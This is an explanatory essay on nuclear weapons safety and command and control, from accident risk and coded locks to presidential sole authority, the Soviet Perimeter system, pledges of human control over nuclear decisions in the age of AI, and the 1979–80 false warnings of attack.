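The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion was poor evidence that the bombs were safe. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Even if each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 32 without one. The clean record therefore could not show whether the bombs met the one-in-a-million limit or were tens of thousands of times worse. It is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because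 several of the early accidents involved bombs without their cores.

Much of what we know about the dispute comes from a history by William Stevens, who spent some 30 years on weapons safety and control at Sandia. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven weapon systems carried by aircraft needed repair or retirement. Sandia staff showed burned and crushed weapon parts at briefings, and defense officials reacted angrily. Stevens says the response was mostly delay. The Pentagon accepted the laboratory's recommendations in principle in 1979, but bombers on alert carried one type of suspect missile until 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ended the practice after Congress and the *Washington Post* had taken up the matter.

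Stevens took part in these disputes and names the officials he opposed, so his account probably favours Sandia. Still, the laboratory's warnings had technical support, and its engineers did not answer to the officers who wanted the weapons on alert. Having safety experts outside the military chain of command helped, but little changed until they had political allies.

### What a second person adds

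Strong links protect against accidents but do much less to stop a trained person who knows how to send the right signals. Power's bombers already had a two-man policy by 1959, and a Sandia report of October 1961 recommended that no one ever have access to a weapon alone. Bombers later got a separate cockpit switch, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intention to release a nuclear bomb.

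Suppose each of two people would wrongly agree to fire 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.01% of the time, a hundred times less often than one person acting alone. But if a tenth of each person's errors come from a shared cause, such as a forged order that fools them both, those errors alone make both people wrong 0.1% of the time. Their remaining errors, at 0.9% each, coincide about 0.008% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, only about nine times less often than one person acting alone.

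The second person also makes it harder to carry out a valid order, which is an example of the always/never problem. If each person independently fails to act 5% of the time, the pair fails 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

| Who must agree | Wrongly fires, independent errors | Wrongly fires, a tenth of errors shared | Fails to carry out a valid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 1% | 5% |
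| Both of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 9.75% |
| All of three | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.7% |

Requiring a third person to agree barely helps when errors have a shared cause. If people's failures to act are independent, letting any two out of three decide is much better for "always" and only slightly worse for "never". Reducing the 0.1% chance of a shared error requires people with different information, training or commanders. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for how often real officers would make these mistakes.

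The rule requires two people to watch each other, so it also fails when one of them gets bored and falls asleep. Bruce Blair, a former officer in the underground centres that controlled Minuteman missiles, wrote that crew members regularly slept on duty.

### A lock on the bomb

The permissive action link, a coded lock for nuclear weapons, was developed in response to worries about American bombs in Europe. In 1960 members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured bases there with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. On one runway the only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

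OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* reports that the committee wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of such weapons. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more of the weapons to allies until there were plans for locks.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes for a lock: stopping a deranged individual, satisfying the legal requirement of American control, preventing soldiers from using a weapon without authority in a crisis, and making a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. But they could not fully protect a stolen weapon unless it destroyed itself when someone tampered with it. In *National Security Action Memorandum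 No. 160* (1962), Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered all the weapons assigned to NATO, including those of American forces. Wiesner estimated that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

The lock is a switch that interrupts one of the weapon's arming circuits until it receives the right number. Agnew's group proposed burying the switch deep inside the weapon, with a cable leading to a socket that soldiers could reach. On some older bombs, an ordinary combination lock covered the socket for a plug that had to be inserted before the bomb could arm.

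A thief can try to guess the code or get around the lock. An early four-digit code had only 10,000 possibilities, and someone trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in under 28 hours. Later locks used 6 or 12 digits and disabled the weapon if someone entered too many wrong codes or tried to cut past the lock. Experts writing in 1987 believed that even a national weapons laboratory with a full set of drawings could not set off such a weapon without the code, though no public test can confirm this.

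### Resistance, and the eight zeros

Officers feared that in a war the code might not arrive or the lock might jam. Wiesner answered that the equipment was simple and that, if necessary, commanders could give the code to the American custodian in the field, making the weapon as ready to use as it had been without a lock. But the lock would then no longer prevent misuse by anyone who had the code.

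Military resistance came partly from wounded pride. Sandia developed sensors that kept a weapon from arming until it had gone through a real launch or drop, and called them "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof-off" personnel. The military eventually accepted locks largely because they let it spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. The locks made each weapon in Europe harder to misuse, but they also removed an objection to putting more weapons there.

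The United States was slow to install coded locks on its nuclear weapons. When two NATO members quarrelled in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller American weapons had none. In 1981 about half of those in Europe still relied on mechanical locks. The Navy mostly did without locks at sea, where foreign troops were unlikely to seize a weapon and messages might not get through.

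In the best-known accusation, Blair wrote in 2004 that the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles from 1962 to 1977 was 00000000, because the Air Force worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. The Pentagon told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported.

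Blair (2015) replied with the missile's own manuals. In a 1973 edition, the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. That alone does not prove that crews would have launched with zeros, but their launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. Blair also quotes the Air Force's own history for 1977, which describes removing the enabling code from the launch centres and sending it with the launch order instead. These documents are hard to reconcile with the official denial. The history matters more than the digits because it shows that crews already had whatever code they needed before 1977. The Air Force made the change because it wanted to let one crew member sleep.

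Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that the Minuteman code belonged to a system that controlled the missile's launch, whereas a permissive action link is part of the warhead. The story therefore does not show that permissive action links failed. These links were mainly meant for weapons that allies or invaders might seize.

Britain trusted its officers for longer than the United States did. Kennedy's order covered American warheads assigned to British forces, but not Britain's own. The BBC reported in 2007 that until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs without a code, using a key like the one for a bicycle lock. In the 1960s the Royal Navy objected to any suggestion that senior officers might defy their orders.

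### Sharing safety with an enemy

An accidental Soviet launch could have killed as many Americans as a deliberate one, so the United States had a selfish reason to help its rival secure its weapons. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) studies when such help succeeded or failed in American dealings with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. Ding identifies the main factors as the technology's complexity and the trust between the two sides.

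A country can fairly safely tell a rival that a coded switch in the arming circuit is a good idea. Helping the rival fit a modern lock is riskier, because the lock's protection depends on how it is built into the weapon. Engineers from both countries would have to discuss details that each normally hides, and the country receiving help might suspect the donor of looking for a way to disable its weapons. Ding's argument explains why goodwill may not be enough, though with so few cases it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of the political relationship.

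It is unclear how far the Soviet Union followed the American example. The United States approached the Soviets about locks as early as 1971, but they showed no interest. According to one American account, the Soviet system relied on people watching other people, though a former Soviet general has implied that technical controls existed at some point.

Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear technology and was eager to learn from the United States. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Their rivalry has since stopped official cooperation on nuclear security, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, helped bring experts from both countries together there in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

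RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It argues that experts should meet before the need is urgent, because earlier contact made later cooperation on locks easier. But it warns that technical help with safety could also make a rival's AI more capable, and suggests that sharing methods of managing risk and reports of incidents may be safer. Incident reports can be sensitive too. The United States withheld much of its technical report on the 1961 Goldsboro crash until 2021.

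## Who could order or fire nuclear weapons: a submarine, a president and an automatic system

A coded lock only helps once a government has decided who should be able to open it. A Soviet submarine in 1962 had no such lock, and its captain could fire a nuclear torpedo with his crew's help. In the United States, the decision to use nuclear weapons has belonged to the president since the 1940s, although for years presidents delegated part of that authority to their generals. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system that could send the launch order after the people entitled to give it were dead.

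### A submarine out of contact

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the US Navy was blockading the island to stop more from arriving. Four Soviet diesel submarines were on their way to Cuba. Each carried ordinary torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Officers from the submarines later disagreed about their orders. By some accounts they needed Moscow's permission to use the nuclear torpedo, but one captain recalled an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could also fire it if an attack broke open the hull.

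On 27 October American destroyers and aircraft caught up with one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives used as a signal to surface. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow a few days earlier, but the submariners said nobody had told them. B-59 could pick up Moscow's broadcasts only near the surface, where it could not safely go with destroyers overhead, so its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no way to find out whether a war had started. The batteries were nearly flat, and parts of the submarine were hotter than 45 °C.

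The best-known part of the story comes from a single witness, Vadim Orlov, who led a team on board that listened in on American radio. His account appeared in a Russian book in 2002. He remembered Savitsky losing his temper, shouting that the war might already have begun, and ordering the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then talked to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, calmed down and decided to surface. Later retellings turned this conversation into a vote of three officers in which only Arkhipov said no.

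Arkhipov gave a different account at a Moscow conference in 1997, the year before he died, and did not claim to have stopped anyone from firing the torpedo. He said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when an American aircraft flew low over the submarine, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and opened fire. The captain, Savitsky, could easily have ordered an emergency dive, Arkhipov said, and once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. But Savitsky got his sight back and saw that the shots were going past the submarine.

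American naval records confirm that the US Navy chased the submarine and dropped practice depth charges, and that the submarine surfaced. Several Soviet officers confirmed that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. The claim that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared rests on Orlov's account. Other submariners have doubted him, and no published document records the order. The popular version, in which one man's veto prevented a nuclear war, goes well beyond this evidence.

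The evidence strongly supports a more modest but still alarming claim, that an exhausted crew with a nuclear weapon was out of contact with its government while American ships set off explosives around it. Any restraint had to come from the crew's orders and their own judgment. If Arkhipov did steady the crew, that was partly luck, because he was aboard B-59 only as a member of the brigade's staff, and most submarines sailed without anyone in his position.

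### Eisenhower's permission in advance

President Eisenhower had the same problem of broken contact on a much larger scale. In the early 1950s the United States had slow communications and hardly any early warning, so an attack might destroy American forces before the White House could send them an order. Eisenhower therefore gave commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the country's leaders, a policy known as pre-delegation.

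*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how the military's permission to use nuclear weapons grew. In April 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain senior commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or means to contact the president. He worried about giving them too much freedom and helped draft the conditions.

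Conditions like these still depend heavily on the judgment of the officer who applies them. In January 1961 Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place anyway.

From 1957 to 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing the orders. Johnson cut back the automatic parts and told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

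Later presidents withdrew the permissions bit by bit. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal one, for the commander of North American air defence, lasted until 1992. American missile submarines kept the technical ability to launch without contact with their leaders until 1997, thirty-five years after B-59. General Robert Kehler, who later ran the American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually decided the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications had made the permissions less necessary, because a commander was less likely to be cut off.

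No American commander ever used the permission, but none faced the attack that would have triggered it. The record is therefore weak evidence of how well the conditions would have worked.

### How the decision came to belong to the president

Sole authority, the president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent, started as a way to prevent their use. Harry Truman had little to do with the orders to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the War Department drafted and approved. On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on a memo that nobody was to drop a third bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

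Wellerstein (2016) explains in *The President and the Bomb* that Truman and his officials came to see the bomb as a political weapon, which only an elected civilian should control. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders wanted custody of the bombs. Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30, which let the president decide on nuclear use whenever he considered it necessary and did not require him to get anyone's agreement.

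Long-range missiles later became a second reason for the same arrangement. A president might have only minutes to respond to an attack, and a committee would take too long to decide.

### From the order to the launch

If satellites detect missiles heading for the United States, officers at warning centres assess the data and bring increasingly senior people, and finally the president, into an emergency conference. A military aide who is always near the president carries a briefcase, known as the football, that holds prepared strike options. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that this briefing may last only 30 seconds and that the president may then have six minutes or less to decide.

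The president can choose a prepared option, ask for a new one or do nothing. To give an order, he proves who he is by reading a code from a card called the biscuit. The Pentagon's command centre then sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the war plan, the launch time and the separate codes that unlock the weapons. Crews check part of the message against a card from their safe. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall them after launch.

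The crews check that the order is genuine but have no say in whether it is a good idea, and the design makes it hard for a few of them to stop it. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. Six of the ten officers could refuse and the squadron would still fire. This protects the president's order against both destroyed launch centres and reluctant officers, so it serves the "always" half of the always/never problem. It also gives a dissenter in a missile squadron much less power than Arkhipov would have had on B-59.

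The steps are nearly the same if the president wants to strike first, except that no incoming missiles set a deadline. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking up the president to report an attack and the president waking up the military to order one. Kehler considers the second case about as unlikely as anything could be when no crisis is already under way. He and other officers point out that the military must refuse an illegal order.

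Blair was not reassured by the generals' talk of refusing illegal orders. The Pentagon sends the launch order directly to the crews, so a general who wanted to stop it would have to send a cancellation, which would almost certainly arrive too late. Military lawyers have also already approved the prepared strike plans, which makes it harder for anyone to object on legal grounds when the order comes. Finally, Blair pointed out that an order can be terrible but legal, and the generals had not talked about refusing an order like that.

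Harold Hering, an Air Force major, asked in 1973 how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. He lost his job over the question. Wellerstein thinks this was because enemies might stop believing American threats if officers could second-guess the president.

### What Schlesinger may have done

In 1974, as the Watergate scandal worsened, President Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and some advisers thought he was unstable. He told reporters that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military to check any emergency order from the White House with him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before acting on it.

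The evidence for this is mixed. Wellerstein calls the story fairly dubious and says that nobody has substantiated it. A reader replied by quoting Schlesinger's obituary in the *New York Times*, according to which Schlesinger confirmed the story years later. That makes it more likely that something of the kind happened, but the confirmation rests on Schlesinger's own memory of an episode that reflects well on him.

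If he did give the instruction, he had no legal authority to do so, as CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, points out. Blair thinks the intervention may have been prudent but set a bad precedent. It would have let two unelected officials override an elected president, and it would have depended on generals choosing to obey them. A government that wants a second person to agree to a nuclear strike would do better to say so in advance.

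### Adding a second consent

Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike usually argue that it keeps the decision with an elected civilian rather than the generals, as Truman wanted, and lets the president respond before incoming missiles destroy the means to do so. Both arguments are strong when an attack is under way. Speed is a much weaker argument for letting the president use nuclear weapons first without anyone else's consent, because in most such cases he can choose when to act.

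*Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh, 2018) argues that the main problem with restricting first use is credibility rather than time. The United States has always kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to protect allies, and an enemy might stop taking that threat seriously if a divided Congress could block it. But Singh also reports that China, India, Israel and Pakistan decide on nuclear use more collectively. If these arrangements work as described, deterrence doesn't require a single decision-maker, though outsiders know little about what those governments would do in a crisis.

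The most restrictive bill comes from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who first introduced it in 2016. *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, by Sirota, quotes its main provisions. The government could not spend money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defence secretary and the country's top military officer had confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies had taken place. Read literally, this definition would also cover launch on warning, when missiles are fired before any enemy warhead has landed.

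Blair saw two practical problems with requiring permission from Congress. Congress might take too long to decide if an enemy seemed about to launch, and once it had given permission, the president could still make a terrible decision alone later in the war.

A milder bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, would require the defence secretary to certify a first strike to the leaders of Congress no more than seven days beforehand. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the secretary would have to confirm that the decision was valid and legal. The requirement would not apply in a declared war, after a nuclear attack, or when American sensors detect an incoming missile. The last exception is understandable, because there might be no time to certify a strike, but it would also remove the check during a false alarm, when a frightened president would most need somebody else's judgement.

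The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the second consent come from within the executive branch. The defence secretary would confirm that a first-use order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair thought this was one of the strongest proposals, partly because it would also protect against hackers forging an order. Singh prefers this kind of check to any role for Congress.

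The president can dismiss both officials, so a president who has a few days could replace them with people who will sign. The rule would therefore protect best against a sudden impulse or a forged message, and least against a determined president who plans ahead. The officials also have to be available. In exercises and real alerts over missile launches, key advisers often failed to join the call in time, and sometimes none of them did. A workable rule would need a list of substitutes, though this matters less for a first strike than for retaliation.

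Scholars also disagree about how far the Constitution lets Congress restrict the president's use of nuclear weapons. The president is commander in chief, but Congress declares war, pays for the weapons and makes rules for the armed forces. Singh points out that Congress could also direct military operations under the Articles of Confederation, and that the Constitution left this power out. He infers that Congress can refuse to buy a weapon but probably cannot tell the president how to use one it has bought. Other scholars think the president's authority to command applies only where Congress has given no instructions. Both bills try to avoid the problem by restricting funding, which Congress clearly controls, but a court might still see this as a limit on the president's command.

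The American war with Iran drew more attention to the proposals in 2026. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Trump had psychological traits that made an unwise nuclear decision more likely. In October, more than 200 civil society groups asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorise nuclear use in Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*). Trump had said on 15 October that he would not use nuclear weapons there, but the groups contrasted this with a series of earlier threats.

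None of this had moved the bills far. Markey and Lieu's bill had 26 co-sponsors in the House and 7 in the Senate when they reintroduced it in January 2025, but its committees had held no hearings by early 2026, according to Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. PolicySoup's page on the certification bill listed it as still in committee in June 2026. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher thinks such legislation is unlikely to move forward in the current political climate. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

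This is out of step with public opinion. Knight-Boyle cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

### Perimeter, the Dead Hand

By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that accurate American missiles could destroy Moscow within minutes, leaving the Soviet arsenal intact but no one alive to command it. The Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand in the West, entered service in 1985 and was meant to ensure that the arsenal would still be fired.

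Most of what outsiders know about the automatic system comes from a few veterans, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems. Blair made the system public in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman later described it in a book based partly on interviews with Yarynich. These accounts agree more on the outline than on the details, and no government has published documents that would settle the differences.

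Perimeter was inactive in peacetime, but the leadership could switch it on during a crisis, which amounted to authorising a launch in advance. Its sensors then monitored light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected any, it checked whether the communication links to the General Staff in Moscow still worked. As long as they did, somebody there could presumably give orders, so the decision stayed with the General Staff.

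If the links were dead, authority passed to a small team of duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Yarynich said that planners had considered and rejected a version without the officers. Other veterans gave different accounts of how much the system could do by itself.

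The officers mattered because the two technical conditions were less independent than they look. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow could set off the sensors and also cut the links to the General Staff, a common-cause failure. Perimeter would have detected much the same signals whether the explosion came from a full American attack, one stray missile or an accident. Full retaliation would then have depended only on whether the leadership had already switched the system on, and whether a few junior officers who believed their government was dead decided to launch.

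Yarynich nevertheless thought that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A Soviet leader who was warned of incoming American missiles, and expected them to kill him, had a strong reason to fire at once. With Perimeter, he could switch it on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and no missiles would be launched, and if it was true, the retaliation would come even if he was dead. This seems right about the incentives, and it is a real advantage over launch on warning. There is no good evidence that Perimeter changed anyone's behaviour, because no published record describes a leader using it in a crisis.

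The standard objection to the claim that the automatic system deterred an attack is that the Soviet government kept it secret. Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so an American planner who hoped to win by destroying Moscow could not be deterred by a system he had never heard of. Stanley Kubrick had made the same point about a doomsday machine in his 1964 satire *Dr. Strangelove*.

Perimeter could not deter the Americans while it was secret, but deterrence was only part of its purpose. It could also calm a Soviet leader, as long as he knew about it. The government may have kept it secret because it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable a system they understood. Yarynich came to think that both countries should be more open about such systems.

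The United States relied on people for the same job. From 1961 to 1990, its Strategic Air Command kept a general in the air at all times, in an aircraft that could send launch orders if the commanders on the ground were dead. Under Furtherance, the president's death would itself trigger a full nuclear response. Although the American orders went to human commanders and the Soviet ones depended on sensors, leaders in both countries had made the crucial decision beforehand, without knowing what the attack would look like.

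### Promises to keep the decision human

Governments now worry that AI could take over part of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in every step critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use them. In the defence act of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out such a decision takes deliberate human action.

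In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the White House's wording, and the official Chinese summary made the same point, as Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly called for human control of nuclear command systems in resolution 80/23. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* in Pravda.Ru, a Russian outlet that is not very reliable.

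Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. On the same day the two leaders and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did put their names to a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it.

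| Commitment | What it covers | In writing? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy review, 2022 | Informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decision | Yes | No, a later administration can replace it |
| US defence act, December 2024 | Carrying out a president's nuclear decision | Yes | It is law, but as a statement of policy without penalties |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in each government's own summary | No |
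| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems | Yes | No |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | No | No |

The newest commitment is the broadest and vaguest. In the interview quoted in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first spoke of humans taking part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might require only that a general approve the campaign.

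China's account was even more general. Xi said that China and the US should make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

Neither government can check any of this in the other's forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a person or a program approves a launch, and a military could change the program after an inspector left. Congress can at least question American officials about their own systems, which gives the statute some force in the United States.

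Even full compliance with a promise of human control might not achieve much. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, kept human officers in the final step, so it would probably have met such a promise. A president who approves a strike after considering a mistaken AI warning for six minutes would meet it too. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 commitment while in government, thinks the main danger from AI in nuclear systems is that it will give decision-makers inaccurate information.

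## False warnings of attack, and what near misses prove

Computers were giving nuclear commanders bad information long before AI. In 1979 and 1980, American screens several times showed Soviet missiles that did not exist, and in 1983 a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles. Nobody fired in response, which some experts think shows that the safeguards worked and others think shows that the world was lucky. Which of them is right affects how reassuring it is that eighty years have passed without a nuclear war.

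### From the satellite to the conference call

The United States looks for missile attacks with satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and radars, which later track the missile itself. Using both protects against common-cause failure, because something that fools one kind of sensor is unlikely to fool the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the system worked at the time of the false alarms.

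All the data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watched for air and missile attacks from inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. They also received data directly from the satellites and from some of the radars that looked for missiles launched from submarines, so their officers could compare two displays.

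The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up many things that weren't missiles. When something looked odd, duty officers at the four posts discussed it in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, more senior people joined a threat assessment conference, and precautions began, such as preparing command aircraft for take-off. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. There were only four threat assessment conferences in that period, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

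### Launch on warning

A false alarm is most dangerous if a country plans to launch on warning. Satellites can report a missile launched from Russia 25 to 30 minutes before it arrives. In that time, officers have to assess the report, find the president and get a decision, and the missiles have to get away. A 1975 RAND report estimated that this last step, from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude, took about seven minutes.

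A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time to respond. On 3 October 1979, an old rocket body falling out of orbit appeared on radar as a missile launched off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom wrote that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

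Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that American officials argued about launch on warning for decades. Around 1960, government planners pointed out that a president could recall bombers but not missiles, and doubted that any warning system would be reliable enough to justify firing. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure enough survived.

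The option to launch on warning nevertheless entered the war plan in the late 1970s. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, thought it would strengthen deterrence, because the Soviet Union would gain little by attacking silos that might be empty when its warheads arrived. Odom objected that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Under a Reagan administration directive, the United States would not depend on launching on warning but would keep Soviet planners guessing about whether it would do so. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama both criticised the quick-launch posture, but neither changed it as president.

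Brown's argument is reasonable for a country whose missiles are all in silos, but weaker for the United States, which can also retaliate from submarines at sea. Launching on warning would save the land-based missiles from destruction but would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Eight minutes later, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive.

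The missiles came from software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers. Its data had somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The alarm escalated to a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but without the president or the defence secretary on board. Officers were able to rule out an attack because the satellites and radars had detected no launches.

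NORAD had been testing software on the same system it used to detect real missiles. It moved the testing to a separate centre, set up for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. This removed the cause, which telling staff to be more careful would not have done.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, thought the reply was insulting and was disturbed by his government's complacency about false alerts.

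### A chip that wrote twos

A 46-cent computer chip caused the next alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. On 28 May 1980 the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random, and thousands of false missiles appeared for a few seconds on the screens of two command posts, but nobody called a conference. NORAD's own officers couldn't see the error because they had no display of outgoing messages.

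In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, uses declassified documents to reconstruct the false alarm of 3 June 1980. At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the screen cleared, but then it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and, a little later, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

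Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was meant to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous. The conference triggered further precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

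Three days later the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Bomber crews started their engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages.

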